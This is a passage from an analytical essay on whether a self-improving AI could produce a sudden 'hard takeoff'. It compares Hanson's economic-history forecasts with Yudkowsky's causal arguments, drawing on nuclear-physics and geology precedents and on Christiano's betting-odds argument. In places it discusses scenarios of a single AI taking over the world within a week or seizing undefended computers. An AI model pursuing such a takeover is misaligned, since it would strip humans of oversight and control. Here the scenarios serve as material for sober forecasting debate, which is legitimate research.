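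Hanson's forecast is an outside view, which means it is based on how similar past cases turned out, whereas an inside view is based on the causes at work in the case itself. Hanson predicts one of the largest changes in history, although people often use "outside view" to mean that things will go on much as before. The change he predicts takes about five years and spreads through the whole economy, while the one in Yudkowsky's scenario takes a week and starts from one machine. Most governments would still struggle to keep up with Hanson's version.

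The forecast rests on very few cases. Hanson suggests two earlier eras, the growth of animal brains and the growth of the universe, but calls them very speculative. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* objected that anyone who looked closely could find many more shifts like these, including the evolution of multicellular life.

The choice of cases also changes the predicted date of the next jump. By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven in the farming era, and ten so far in the industrial era, so another jump seems overdue. But brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era lasts for that many doublings, the jump comes around 2075. Hanson wrote that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we see. When Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if the series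 broke, Hanson put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

### Sixty years without an explosion

Some critics cite the time that has passed without an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years without one since Good's paper should make people more sceptical that an AI catastrophe will happen soon. He adds that no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, that attempts at it level off after a cycle or two, and that people devised every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025.

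Most of those sixty years are almost no evidence against the scenario, because Good's claim was conditional. He expected an explosion once machines surpassed people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no AI could do AI research at all. Someone who expects an explosion only after machines reach that point and someone who never expects one would both have predicted no explosion in those years.

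The lack of a precedent begins to count against a hard takeoff once AI does a large share of AI research. In May 2026 Reed wrote that AI systems were starting to build themselves. El Louadi listed recursive self-improvement as unobserved, which is no longer true in Ord's broad sense of the term. His description of current models as narrow also looks out of date after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026. He is still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. If AI comes to do most AI research and progress fails to accelerate for several years, that will be much better evidence against an intelligence explosion than the previous sixty years without one. A sceptic needn't wait for that evidence. Reed's doubts about rapid superintelligence, for example, rest on where AI can get practice.

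El Louadi also presents figures that seem to show diminishing returns. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100, so gains in points have to shrink near the top. Going from 50 to 66.1 removes 32 percent of a model's errors, while going from 90 to 93.6 removes 36 percent. The rise in spending is more relevant, because we would expect it if ideas were getting harder to find. As the growth model shows, that alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

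He also cites scaling laws as support. These are curves that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, and they have held across more than six orders of magnitude without a sudden bend. But each curve shows what a given method achieves with more resources, so an intelligence explosion could happen without any bend in the curve if AI kept finding better methods at an increasing rate.

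### Socrates and the hemlock

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that different problems call for different methods. In *The Weak Inside View*, he notes that engineers could plot the first moon rocket's path before launch because they could predict each part precisely. When many similar cases exist and people are habitually too optimistic, as in project planning, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan. He argues that a self-improving AI fits neither description, because its parts are hard to predict and the causes of progress would change. For such a case he recommends a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

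His example is Moore's law. All the data behind it came from people whose brains ran at the same speed. He argued that progress ought to speed up if minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, however steady the curve had been. He wouldn't bet against someone who in 2008 extended the curve to 2015, since the same kind of engineers would be doing the work. Extending it past the arrival of superintelligence assumes that the pace of progress doesn't depend on who does the engineering.

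In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky contrasts two ways of predicting what will happen to Socrates when he drinks hemlock. We can group Socrates with other people, who die when they drink hemlock, and expect him to die too. Or we can reason from chemistry. Hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles, and Socrates has such junctions. The chemical argument would work even if nobody had ever seen a person drink hemlock, because it relies on what we know about organic molecules in general. Similarly, Yudkowsky wrote, nothing like the origin of life had happened before, but the atoms involved behaved as they always had.

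A commenter complained that the example sets a five-year-old's reasoning against a college graduate's. The example does show that we can predict an unprecedented event if it is a new arrangement of familiar parts. But the chemist's confidence is justified only because chemists have studied so many other molecules. They tested their theory on familiar cases before applying it to unfamiliar ones, just as Hanson recommends, so the example supports him as much as it supports Yudkowsky.

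Partial knowledge of causes can also mislead. Curare, a plant poison that South American hunters put on their arrows, blocks the same junctions between nerves and muscles. Hunters can safely eat the animals they shoot with it, because very little of the poison passes from the gut into the blood. Someone who knew only that curare blocks these junctions would expect it to kill anyone who swallowed it. Seeing a few people eat the meat safely would correct that mistake.

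Some parts of the case for a hard takeoff, like well-tested chemistry, have strong evidence behind them. Computers switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and anyone can copy a program. But the speed of a takeoff also depends heavily on how much a gain in an AI's ability would help it make the next gain, and in 2008 nobody had similar evidence about that.

The weak inside view also yields only weak conclusions. Yudkowsky wrote that he could perhaps say that things should speed up, but not that a doubling time should be cut in half. But predicting a hard takeoff requires saying how long something will take. If designing a new chip takes six months and building it takes another six, a million-fold increase in the speed of thought only halves the total, so his qualitative prediction would be correct even though there was no hard takeoff.

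### Which past cases are similar?

Outside views have a good reputation because they work in cases such as homework. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, and said they had finished similar work one day early in the past. They would have forecast better by ignoring their plans and assuming they would finish when they had before. This works because the students and their habits hardly change from one essay to the next. Yudkowsky compares each new essay to another ball drawn from the same barrel.

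It is much less clear which barrel a self-improving AI comes from. The set of past cases that an outside view treats as similar is its reference class, and different classes give very different forecasts:

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | What it suggests for self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economic eras | Farming and industry made growth 60 to 250 times faster | World output doubles within weeks or months, after some years of transition |
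| Inventions | Fire, writing and computers left the growth rate of their era about the same | AI is useful but growth stays near its current rate |
| New software tools | Engelbart's ideas spread, but his team did not pull ahead | Many companies benefit and none takes over |
| New species | Few grew a thousandfold, but humans came to dominate the rest | Probably little, with a small chance of a takeover |
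| New kinds of design process | Natural selection and human design broke with everything before them | Forecasts based on trends are far too cautious |
| Prophecies of a new world | Supposedly, none came true | Nothing much happens |

Yudkowsky calls this contest "reference class tennis". He proposed the class of new design processes to show how easy it is to produce a rival class. The LessWrong writer taw proposed the class of failed prophecies as grounds for dismissing the whole idea. Yudkowsky observed that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right cases all along.

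Hanson answered that it was unfair to say he was trying to end the discussion, since he had spent a long time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had done much more than project the next jump from the last three. He agreed that inside and outside views form a continuum, and said the main issue was how well grounded their concepts are. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson usually didn't try to cut debate short, but thought Hanson's original post had discouraged people from relying on other arguments.

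Hanson used causal reasoning to choose among his own precedents. Humans left chimpanzees far behind, whereas farming and industry spread more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information, which leaks more easily between human societies than between species. So he expected a worldwide jump, unless the barriers to sharing information between AI projects were more like those between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought the barriers would be high, because AIs with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Their debate had moved from which event AI resembles to how easily one project can copy another, which people can investigate before a takeoff.

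One remedy for reference class tennis is to use several classes at once, as *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends. The paper also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Using several classes is sensible when their forecasts are fairly close, as when a builder compares a new house with others of the same size and others on the same street. For a hard takeoff, the forecasts run from nothing happening to the end of human dominance, so an average depends almost entirely on the weight each class gets. Setting those weights means deciding whether AI research is more like farming or more like a prophecy, which again requires some view of what causes growth.

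### Several theories for the same few points

Even people who agree on the reference class may draw different conclusions from it. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky warns that several theories can fit the same past equally well. Moore's law might describe how computing power rises with time, with investment, or with the amount of thinking that human researchers do. All three fit the record because time, money and research rose together, but their predictions differ once the researchers are AIs running on the latest chips.

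Long-run economic growth has the same problem. Hanson describes it as a series of steady exponentials with sudden jumps between them. According to *Phase Transitions and AGI*, the economist Michael Kremer's model fits the same history with a single curve. On Kremer's account, larger populations produce new technology faster, so growth accelerates as long as population grows with technology. If AI can replace human labour, it could make up for slowing population growth and put the economy back on that accelerating path. Hanson's series instead implies steady growth until the next jump. Kremer also tested his theory beyond the curve by checking whether isolated societies that started with more people had faster technological growth. This is the kind of nearby test Hanson asks for, and a theory that passes it deserves more trust than one that only fits the growth curve.

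*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether economic history is relevant at all. It gives the example of asking whether a single 100-megaton nuclear bomb, dropped on New York, would cause human extinction. The bomb would devastate the economy within minutes, while past economic transitions took far longer. Nobody would treat this break with the trend as a reason to doubt that the bomb could kill everyone. We would have to work out how much energy the bomb releases and what that energy does before we could tell whether economic trends were relevant.

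The example shows that a trend can be irrelevant and that we have to think about causes to find this out, but it doesn't show that such thinking will be reliable about AI. Physicists had well-tested equations for explosions and measurements of many smaller bombs, while there was no comparable theory of self-improvement. The example also doesn't rule out using trends and causal reasoning together. Someone could expect AI to follow the economic pattern unless there were good evidence of a mechanism that would break it.

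Hanson replied in the comments that the essay called his estimates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates, only an appeal to uncertainty. Its author answered that there are simple AI designs that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path from today to the first of them should be long. This answer gives no reason to think the path is short. But Hanson's complaint doesn't make his own estimates reliable either, since a pattern with two or three jumps may justify great uncertainty. Forethought and others have since tried to estimate the speed of a takeoff from AI research itself, which gives both sides an alternative to economic history.

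### Is "optimisation" a tested concept?

Hanson could fairly ask Yudkowsky to meet the same standard. Yudkowsky's central concept was the optimisation process, meaning anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random would almost never produce something that could carry passengers, so whatever makes cars must be very good at finding rare arrangements. Natural selection and human thought are optimisation processes in this sense. Both have mostly improved other things and seldom themselves, and Yudkowsky expected that an AI which redesigned itself would break this pattern.

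Yudkowsky objected that using "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumes Hanson's conclusion. A commenter on *Whence Your Abstractions?* replied that "optimisation process" is a very broad concept too. Grouping evolution, engineers and future AI together also requires evidence that they behave alike in the ways that matter.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes to the optimisation process itself matter most, growth should have increased most with natural selection and human culture, and less with cells, sex, writing and science. He looked at five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 600 million years ago. Perhaps two matched the smaller kind of change, and none matched the larger. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to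 have increased growth by similar factors, although the theory appeared to predict a much larger increase for humans. Hanson also thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

Yudkowsky admitted that it had never occurred to him to derive such predictions. He also thought that population and output were poor measures of optimisation. A new kind of wolf that used 10 percent more energy but was 20 percent better at hunting would replace the old kind. If the supply of rabbits were fixed, the land would then support about 9 percent fewer wolves, even though evolution had produced a better hunter. Sexual reproduction might likewise have made evolution faster without leaving an obvious mark in the fossil record.

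This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the theory's support, because if the effects it describes are too hidden in history to contradict it, they are also too hidden to confirm it. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed up growth if earlier ones had no clear connection with past accelerations. Yudkowsky could answer that faster researchers should make faster progress, and that seems very likely. But this answer relies on ordinary knowledge about research and hardly needs a general theory of optimisation.

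Yudkowsky then asked whether Hanson's concepts could handle the case in dispute. If computers had become able to run a human-level researcher in 1970, would Moore's law have continued at the same pace, and which tested theory could we use to answer that? Hanson pointed to an early growth model of his own, based on the standard idea that productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the model included cheaper labour but left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions one could add to a standard model before it no longer counted as vetted.

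Hanson said that simple economic models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. But these aren't always interchangeable. A hundred mathematicians working for one year can't build on earlier results as well as one mathematician working for a hundred years. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently. Such a model would still draw on economics, but the part that matters most for a hard takeoff would be new. Ord's equations are similar in that they take a standard model of human research and have AI do the research.

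Vetting is therefore a matter of degree, and both men were applying partly tested ideas to an untested case. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use unvetted concepts. He suggests ways to check concepts, such as looking for examples to see which claims hold, or applying two related concepts to the same case and comparing the answers. These checks are as useful for a growth model as for a theory of optimisation. A commenter warned against just trusting respected experts, since physicians were respected for centuries while getting most of medicine wrong.

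### What each side can concede

Hanson can accept that choosing a reference class takes causal reasoning and that his rule will sometimes miss an important event. Yudkowsky asked him how an observer could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before it appeared. Hanson replied that some observers might well have lacked enough evidence. He could add that a rule loose enough to catch every such event would also produce many false alarms.

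Yudkowsky can accept that most untested theories are wrong and that trends are a good guide while their causes stay the same. He can also give up the claim that history supports his theory of optimisation. His view would then rest on narrower premises, such as the speed of computers and the effect of better AI on AI research.

Neither man can get his odds from the argument about precedents alone. Hanson gave at least a 25 percent chance that the series of growth eras would not continue roughly as before, and a single AI taking over within a week would be one way for that to happen. To put the chance of such a takeover below 1 percent, he has to think it accounts for less than a twenty-fifth of the chance that the series breaks. His reasons for thinking so are mostly causal, such as the many small insights that useful tools need and the ease with which competitors learn from one another.

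If Yudkowsky shows that economic history is a poor guide to self-improving AI, he removes one reason to think a hard takeoff unlikely, but he doesn't give a reason to think it likely. To defend a probability above 10 percent, he needs a theory of self-improvement that deserves some trust before a takeoff happens.

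## Has theory foretold unprecedented events before?

Physicists have sometimes had to decide how far to trust a theory about something that, as far as anyone knew, had never happened. In 1942 they correctly expected a pile of uranium and graphite to sustain a chain reaction. They also calculated, correctly, that atomic bombs would not set fire to the air. But in 1954 they badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb, and in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of his day, gave an age for the Earth that was more than forty times too low. Kelvin's mathematics was sound, but he knew much less about the inside of the Earth than the physicists of 1942 knew about uranium.

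### The chain reaction, from guess to measurement

In the autumn of 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". Herbert Anderson recounts in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* that Szilard thought of a way to produce it as he crossed a London street. If a neutron could split an atom of some element, and the atom released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the reaction would be splitting as many atoms at once as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

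This reasoning was conditional, like Good's argument about machines that design machines. Szilard knew what would follow if such an element existed, but not whether one did. He guessed beryllium, and in 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of the reaction. Beryllium turned out to be stable. His theory of chain reactions was correct, but for five years he knew of no material that could produce one.

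At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons split uranium. Anderson writes that even then, nothing guaranteed that the splitting atoms would release neutrons. Enrico Fermi thought it likely, because the fragments would have more neutrons than they could hold. Within weeks, two groups at Columbia University and one in France set out to measure any neutrons released. The Columbia groups also needed to know how readily neutrons split uranium, since a chain reaction would be impossible if they did so too rarely. The first results were encouraging but inconclusive, so Szilard, Fermi and Anderson collaborated on a larger experiment.

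The physicist Cameron Reed explains a further obstacle in *Piles of piles* (2020). Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb the fast neutrons that fission releases. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so physicists spread lumps of uranium through a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, such as very pure graphite.

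Whether this works depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. Physicists call it k, but it is unrelated to the k in the growth equations. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons produce 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 neutrons in all. At 0.99 the total is 100,000, and at 0.999 it is a million. At 1 the total has no limit, and above 1 every generation is larger than the last.

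Fermi could measure k without building a working pile. He put a neutron source at one end of a small pile and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with distance, which showed what k would be if the pile were infinitely large. An early pile at Columbia gave about 0.87, so no pile of those materials could have worked at any size. According to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008), purer uranium oxide raised the figure to 1.04 in August 1942. Fermi's team then had good reason to think that a big enough pile would work, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

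German physicists had much the same theory but a bad measurement. In January 1941, Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbs too many neutrons. Cameron Reed explains that this error made the German project turn to heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and that the project had still not achieved a self-sustaining reaction by the end of the war.

Fermi's team measured the neutron activity at the centre of their Chicago pile after each stage of its construction, and Fermi (1952) lists the measurements in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. He divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. The result would have stayed constant if k for an infinite pile were exactly 1, and would fall to zero when the real pile could sustain a reaction.

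| Layers built | Activity at the centre (counts a minute) | Radius squared divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

A straight line through the figures for 45 and 51 layers reaches zero near layer 54, and a line through the figures for 51 and 54 layers reaches zero near layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57. On 2 December 1942, Fermi correctly predicted which withdrawal of the control rod would start the reaction.

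But his theory was slightly wrong. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached the critical point at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the small piles had given values of k about 0.003 or 0.004 too low, which is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. Builders who relied on the calculation alone could have gone well past the critical point without realising it. The error did no harm because the team checked the pile at every stage.

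### From uranium to AI

Yudkowsky used the pile as a model for self-improving AI in a 2008 post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. When k is 0.9994, the number of neutrons halves about every 1,155 generations, and when k is 1.0006, it doubles in about the same number. One more layer of bricks may be enough to move a pile from the first case to the second. Yudkowsky suggested asking what the equivalent of k is for AI, meaning how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average.

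The comparison helps answer the argument that self-improvement will stay harmless because it has been harmless so far. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky gives the example of compilers, the programs that turn code into a form computers can run. An optimising compiler can process its own code and become faster, but it still produces the same output as before, so repeating the process gains nothing. Decades of experience with such loops are weak evidence about a loop in which each improvement leads to more than one other.

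But crossing the threshold may matter much less for AI than for uranium. In a pile without an outside source of neutrons, the reaction dies out if k is below 1. In the growth model, AI keeps improving even if the returns to research are slightly below 1, and almost as fast as if they were slightly above 1. A sudden change at the threshold would need another cause.

Neutrons also behave far more regularly than researchers. One fission of uranium-235 is much like the next, so the k that Fermi measured in August was still a good guide in December. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and that a self-improving AI would therefore not grow at a smooth, calculable rate. A commenter on *Recursion Magic* adds that people in an economy, unlike neutrons, can choose not to put their gains back into the process. An AI company, for instance, could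 use its extra computing power to serve customers instead of to do research.

The largest difference is in what people knew beforehand. One commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* thought Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, since he was applying an established theory. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism, stated his predictions in advance and confirmed them by experiment, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events and Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. The second comment is fairer, because economists developed Hanson's theory by studying human economies, while Fermi's team tested theirs on the same materials that went into the final pile.

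*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his pile. It treats this as a reason for caution, arguing that if scientists know some number of bricks will cause an explosion but can't agree on the number, they should stop adding bricks. That is good advice if there is reason to believe the threshold exists. But every model of the bricks in the supplement's imagined debate includes a dangerous threshold, while only some models of self-improvement predict that growth accelerates. Not knowing where a threshold lies can justify caution, but it doesn't make a hard takeoff more likely.

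### Why the air did not catch fire

Some physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough heat to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos wrote up a detailed answer in August 1946, a year after the first test, so we can't be sure they used exactly the same reasoning before the test.

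Their argument compared how fast a nuclear fire in air would produce energy with how fast it would lose it, because the fire can spread only if it produces energy faster. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily through the transparent air nearby. Physicists understood this loss well, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The Los Alamos physicists therefore assumed a fusion rate about as high as the size of the nuclei allowed, and a large release of energy from every reaction. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

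The Los Alamos physicists who calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere didn't need the true rate of nitrogen fusion, because they had an upper limit for it. The same method could in principle rule out a hard takeoff, if someone could show that a self-improving AI needs many training runs and that each must take some minimum time. But the limit on nitrogen fusion came from physics, which no engineer can alter, and nobody has found an equally firm limit for training runs.

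The physicists still allowed a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they recommended further work because the experimental basis was unsatisfactory. Neither the atomic bombs nor the much larger hydrogen bombs ignited the air, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, since nobody would have survived to record it if they had. Better evidence came in 1979, when two physicists calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Even if the oceans had twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

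### A bomb more than twice as powerful as predicted

The United States exploded the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 people in the Marshall Islands to radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, where one of the crew died. The exposure was due partly to the yield and partly to a change in wind direction.

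Castle Bravo had much more precedent than Fermi's pile. Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, notes that the United States had already exploded a hydrogen device of 10.4 megatons in 1952. The earlier device used liquid fuel and was too bulky to be a practical weapon, whereas Bravo used a solid compound of lithium. Bravo's designers were extending a theory that had already worked at full scale, but their predicted yield was still off by more than a factor of two.

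The usual explanation, which both Wellerstein and If Anyone Builds It give, is that the designers forgot about part of the fuel. Lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert. But fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The explanation sounds plausible because physicists' estimate of how readily this reaction happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

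But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that this explanation is false. Using modern computer codes, researchers at Los Alamos, where they work, recently found that lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, ran an independent check and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully known.

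Bravo's designers correctly predicted that the bomb would work but misjudged how powerful it would be. Someone forecasting an AI takeoff could likewise be right that AI will speed up AI research but badly misjudge how much. Nobody has an equivalent of the 1952 test to calibrate such a forecast, so it needs a much wider margin of error than the designers would have given theirs.

### Kelvin's young Earth

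Kelvin's case concerns a past that nobody had observed, instead of a future event. In 1862 he calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it began as molten rock at about 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit and had since lost heat only by conduction, as a hot brick does. Near the surface of such a body, temperature rises steeply with depth at first and more gently as it cools. The time since cooling began is therefore:

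**t = (T/G)² / πκ**

T is the difference between the Earth's starting temperature and its surface temperature, G is how fast temperature rises with depth, and κ (kappa) measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Underground measurements showed a rise of about one degree for every 50 feet, so T/G is 350,000 feet. With κ at 400 square feet a year, this gives an age of about 98 million years. Kelvin allowed for anything from 20 million to 400 million years, and later favoured the lower end. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times his upper limit.

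The theory of heat conduction was sound, and experimenters had tested it thoroughly. Radioactivity, which physicists discovered only in 1896, produces heat inside the Earth, but adding this heat to Kelvin's model hardly changes his answer, because in 100 million years conduction could bring heat to the surface only from the outermost hundred kilometres or so. Radioactivity therefore explains little of Kelvin's error, although people often blame it.

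The more serious mistake was to assume that heat moves through the deep interior only by conduction. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed this out in 1895. If heat travels more easily deep inside the Earth, it keeps the rock near the surface warm for much longer, and the same underground measurements fit an age of billions of years. We now know that hot rock in the mantle flows slowly and carries heat upwards. Perry found the problem without knowing about radioactivity, by looking for the assumption that would change the answer most if it were false.

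People later blamed the errors of Kelvin and the designers of Bravo on real effects that their calculations had left out or treated crudely, but those effects were not the main causes. If people can blame the wrong omission even when they know the result, they will find it harder still to say in advance what a theory of takeoff has left out.

### How much can four cases tell us?

The chain reaction shows that people can foresee an event without a precedent. It also fits Hanson's advice to test a theory on nearby cases first. But Kelvin had a well-tested theory too, so one has to know that no important part is missing as well as test the parts. Kelvin couldn't experiment on a small version of the Earth, but Fermi could check for missing parts because his small piles contained the same materials as the large one, and any unknown effect would probably have shown up in them.

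Four chosen cases can't show how often such predictions succeed. These are famous because of how they turned out, and few people remember failed ideas like a chain reaction in beryllium. A fair estimate would require a list of predictions chosen without knowing the results.

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasting exercises that covered ten years or more, and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and there was seldom a simple alternative forecast to compare them with. The accuracy of long-range forecasting therefore remains largely unknown, and these findings don't show that it is poor.

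The record on AI looks worse. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. The three researchers concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that their judgement about when AI would arrive was unreliable. This is a reason to distrust confident dates for a takeoff, but a weaker reason to doubt that the mechanism would work. The researchers also found that explicit models did better than expert judgement alone. Kelvin's model was explicit and still wrong, but because he had stated his assumptions, Perry could identify the one that mattered.

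## Have the arguments made predictions that could be checked early?

People can test a theory about a future event in advance if it implies something about the years before the event. A geologist who expects a volcano to erupt because molten rock is rising beneath it should also expect the ground to swell and small earthquakes to become more common. If a year passes without either, the geologist has less reason to think the rock is rising. But someone who thinks the volcano could erupt without warning has nothing to check until it does.

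Theories of takeoff differ in how early they can be checked. Christiano's implies that AI will become very valuable to the economy well before it is powerful enough to take over, and people can watch for that. Yudkowsky's fits almost any amount of progress before that point, so critics have asked him for advance predictions, that is, to derive claims about observable events from his theory and state them before the events happen.

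### Ngo's request

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long written exchange. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky's early work on recursive self-improvement had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and had paid too little attention to how messy such ideas become in the real world. AI had since advanced a great deal because companies trained neural networks with far more computing power, and systems that redesigned themselves had contributed little.

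Yudkowsky answered that calling the world messy is uninformative unless you can say which way the mess will shift the result. Ngo thought he could say, since the mess usually shifts things away from whatever the abstraction describes. Yudkowsky admitted to a different mistake: he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to advance and missed a duller way that came first. He compared this to a company that never faces the exciting problem of serving a million users because it fails earlier, when it can't hire enough programmers.

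Yudkowsky insisted that his original argument still stood, because he had meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human ability, not how it would reach it. Ngo replied that the argument also assumed, without stating it, that nothing else would make self-improvement less important. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such premises aloud. This premise matters for takeoff speed. An AI that begins to improve itself in a world already full of capable AI systems has fewer undefended computers to seize than the lone AI in *Hard takeoff*, even if Yudkowsky was right about the feedback loop.

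Ngo then asked for successful predictions from expected utility theory, on which an agent weighs each outcome by how much it wants it and how likely it is. Yudkowsky uses this theory to argue that powerful AI will be dangerous, not to estimate takeoff speed, but the same dispute about predictions arises over both.

Yudkowsky replied that a deep theory may make few new predictions, because people have already noticed most of what it implies. His example was evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, so nobody counts it as a success, but without evolution animals would have no reason to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. He said that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them still make forecasts, but use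 theories they haven't stated.

Ngo accepted that known facts can support a theory, but he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits them. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory could imply so much about things nobody can check yet without implying anything new that people can check now.

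Ngo has the better case on takeoff speed. Old facts are evidence for a theory only if rival theories would have led us to expect something different. Yudkowsky's main example was that humans evolved to live on the savannah but went to the Moon. This is some evidence that general intelligence can reach far beyond its original purpose, but it fits a takeoff of thirty years as well as one of a week.

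Yudkowsky's own standard also supports only modest confidence. He said he would be very confident in a detailed formal theory whose advance predictions had come true. He had no such theory, and compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has worked out roughly which way is north but shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. In another conversation with Ngo, he granted that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, because Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had made something like an advance prediction about the model.

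### Alice and Bob

Christiano argues that time tests the two views unequally. Suppose Alice says the world will end at time 1, while Bob says it will end at a random time between 0 and 1, and we start by giving them even odds. Alice was certain that the first half would be uneventful, and Bob thought there was a 50 percent chance of that. If it is uneventful, the odds become two to one, so Alice's chance of being right rises to two thirds. Bob gave only a 10 percent chance to nine uneventful tenths, so if they occur, the odds become ten to one and Alice rises to 91 percent. After an uneventful period of length t, the general result is:

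**Chance that Alice is right = 1/(2 − t)**

Until the world ends, every observation favours Alice. Bob isn't being evasive, since his theory implies that there will be no warning. But the test is still fair to him, because Alice took a risk that he didn't. If the world had ended before time 1, that would have refuted her.

Christiano compared Alice, who expects a slow takeoff, with Bob, who expects a fast one, and tracked progress by AI's yearly revenue instead of time. He supposed that on the fast view, revenue just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Early in 2023, he guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year. Passing those first two of the six steps without a takeoff multiplies the odds of a slow takeoff by 1.5. Reaching $100 billion without one would multiply the original odds by 3, and reaching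 $1 trillion would multiply them by 6. Someone who began at even odds would put the chance of a slow takeoff at 60 percent at $1 billion, 75 percent at $100 billion and 86 percent at $1 trillion.

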